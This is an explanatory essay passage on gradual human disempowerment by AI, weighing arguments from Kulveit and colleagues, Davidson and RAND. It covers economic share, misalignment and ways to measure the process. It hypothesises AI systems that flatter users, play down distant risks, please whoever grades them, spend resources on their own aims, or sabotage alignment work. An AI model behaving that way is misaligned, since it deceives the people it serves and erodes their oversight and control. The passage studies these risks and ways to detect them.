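Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people have a shrinking share of influence but may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose workers now receive 60 of a total income of 100. If the economy grows to 1,000 and they receive 100 through public payments, they are richer, but their share of income has fallen from 60 to 10 per cent.

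Whether they can live on that 100 depends on prices. If food, housing and energy used to cost them 30 and now cost 50, they are still better off. If AI companies bid up land and energy until the same necessities cost 150, their 100 is not enough, even though the economy is ten times larger.

A relative loss of influence could be hard to notice because ordinary economic statistics would look excellent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls this possibility a "Hollow Economy", with enormous measured activity but little human control. Kulveit and colleagues regard even a comfortable version as a great loss, because people could no longer direct resources towards the future they wanted. Davidson replies that handing decisions to aligned and more competent AI could give people more of what they want. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice has not obviously lost control of their health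 if they can still refuse the advice or change doctors.

### Does the account need misaligned AI?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, because each system might follow its instructions while society drifts away from what people want. This is plausible for people who neither own nor control AI. A company's AI can be fully aligned with its owners when it replaces workers, and a government's AI can be fully aligned with an autocrat.

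The claim that everyone loses power also requires that either the owners fail to cooperate, as Critch describes, or their AI systems do not fully serve them. Davidson finds the account most distinctive when AI is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. Such an AI might flatter its users, play down distant risks and make decisions that only look good. An AI that has learned to please whoever grades its work could behave this way.

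Davidson also constructs a case where everyone loses as a result. About 20 companies compete to sell frontier AI, and customers prefer systems that flatter them and give them an advantage over other people. Users gradually accept AI systems that spend some resources on their own aims. Those who want honest AI become a minority, partly because they start fewer AI companies. The human share of resources shrinks without anyone seizing them.

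An intermediate level of misalignment might not last. Millions of AI systems could be working on alignment while it develops, and somewhat better-aligned AI could help build AI that is better aligned still. If the AI systems sabotaged that work instead, the danger would be the familiar one of AI that seeks power. A gradual loss of influence for all humans therefore depends on intermediate misalignment persisting for years, or on people choosing not to fix it.

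### What could show the process under way

Davidson suggests that society can postpone much of its response because a gradual problem will become easier to understand. Waiting works only if people can detect the problem while they can still act. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much AI spends without supervision. For culture and politics, they suggest tracking how much popular content AI creates, how hard laws are to understand and how AI takes part in lobbying.

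RAND suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision an AI controls. People might override an AI less often either because its advice has improved or because they have stopped checking it. An auditor could tell which by slipping in some bad recommendations and checking how often people reject them.

A fall in the share of income that goes to workers would likewise support only the first step of the argument. The next step is that institutions respond less to people they no longer need. Researchers could test this step by checking whether governments that rely more on AI revenue invest less in education or change policy less often when voters want them to. If governments stayed as responsive as before, the central mechanism would look weak, at least at that level of automation. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points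 out that people would still be able to vote and regulate AI, but continued elections would be weaker evidence against the mechanism, because Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to survive even as they lose their effect.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates how much influence people have now from the chance they will lose it permanently. A city might let AI run its water system but keep trained engineers who take over for a week every year. Another might require an official to approve every decision but employ nobody who could run the system without the AI. The first city's staff make fewer decisions, but they could take back control more easily. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test this ability, which they could do by switching the AI off for a trial period and seeing whether people can still do the work.
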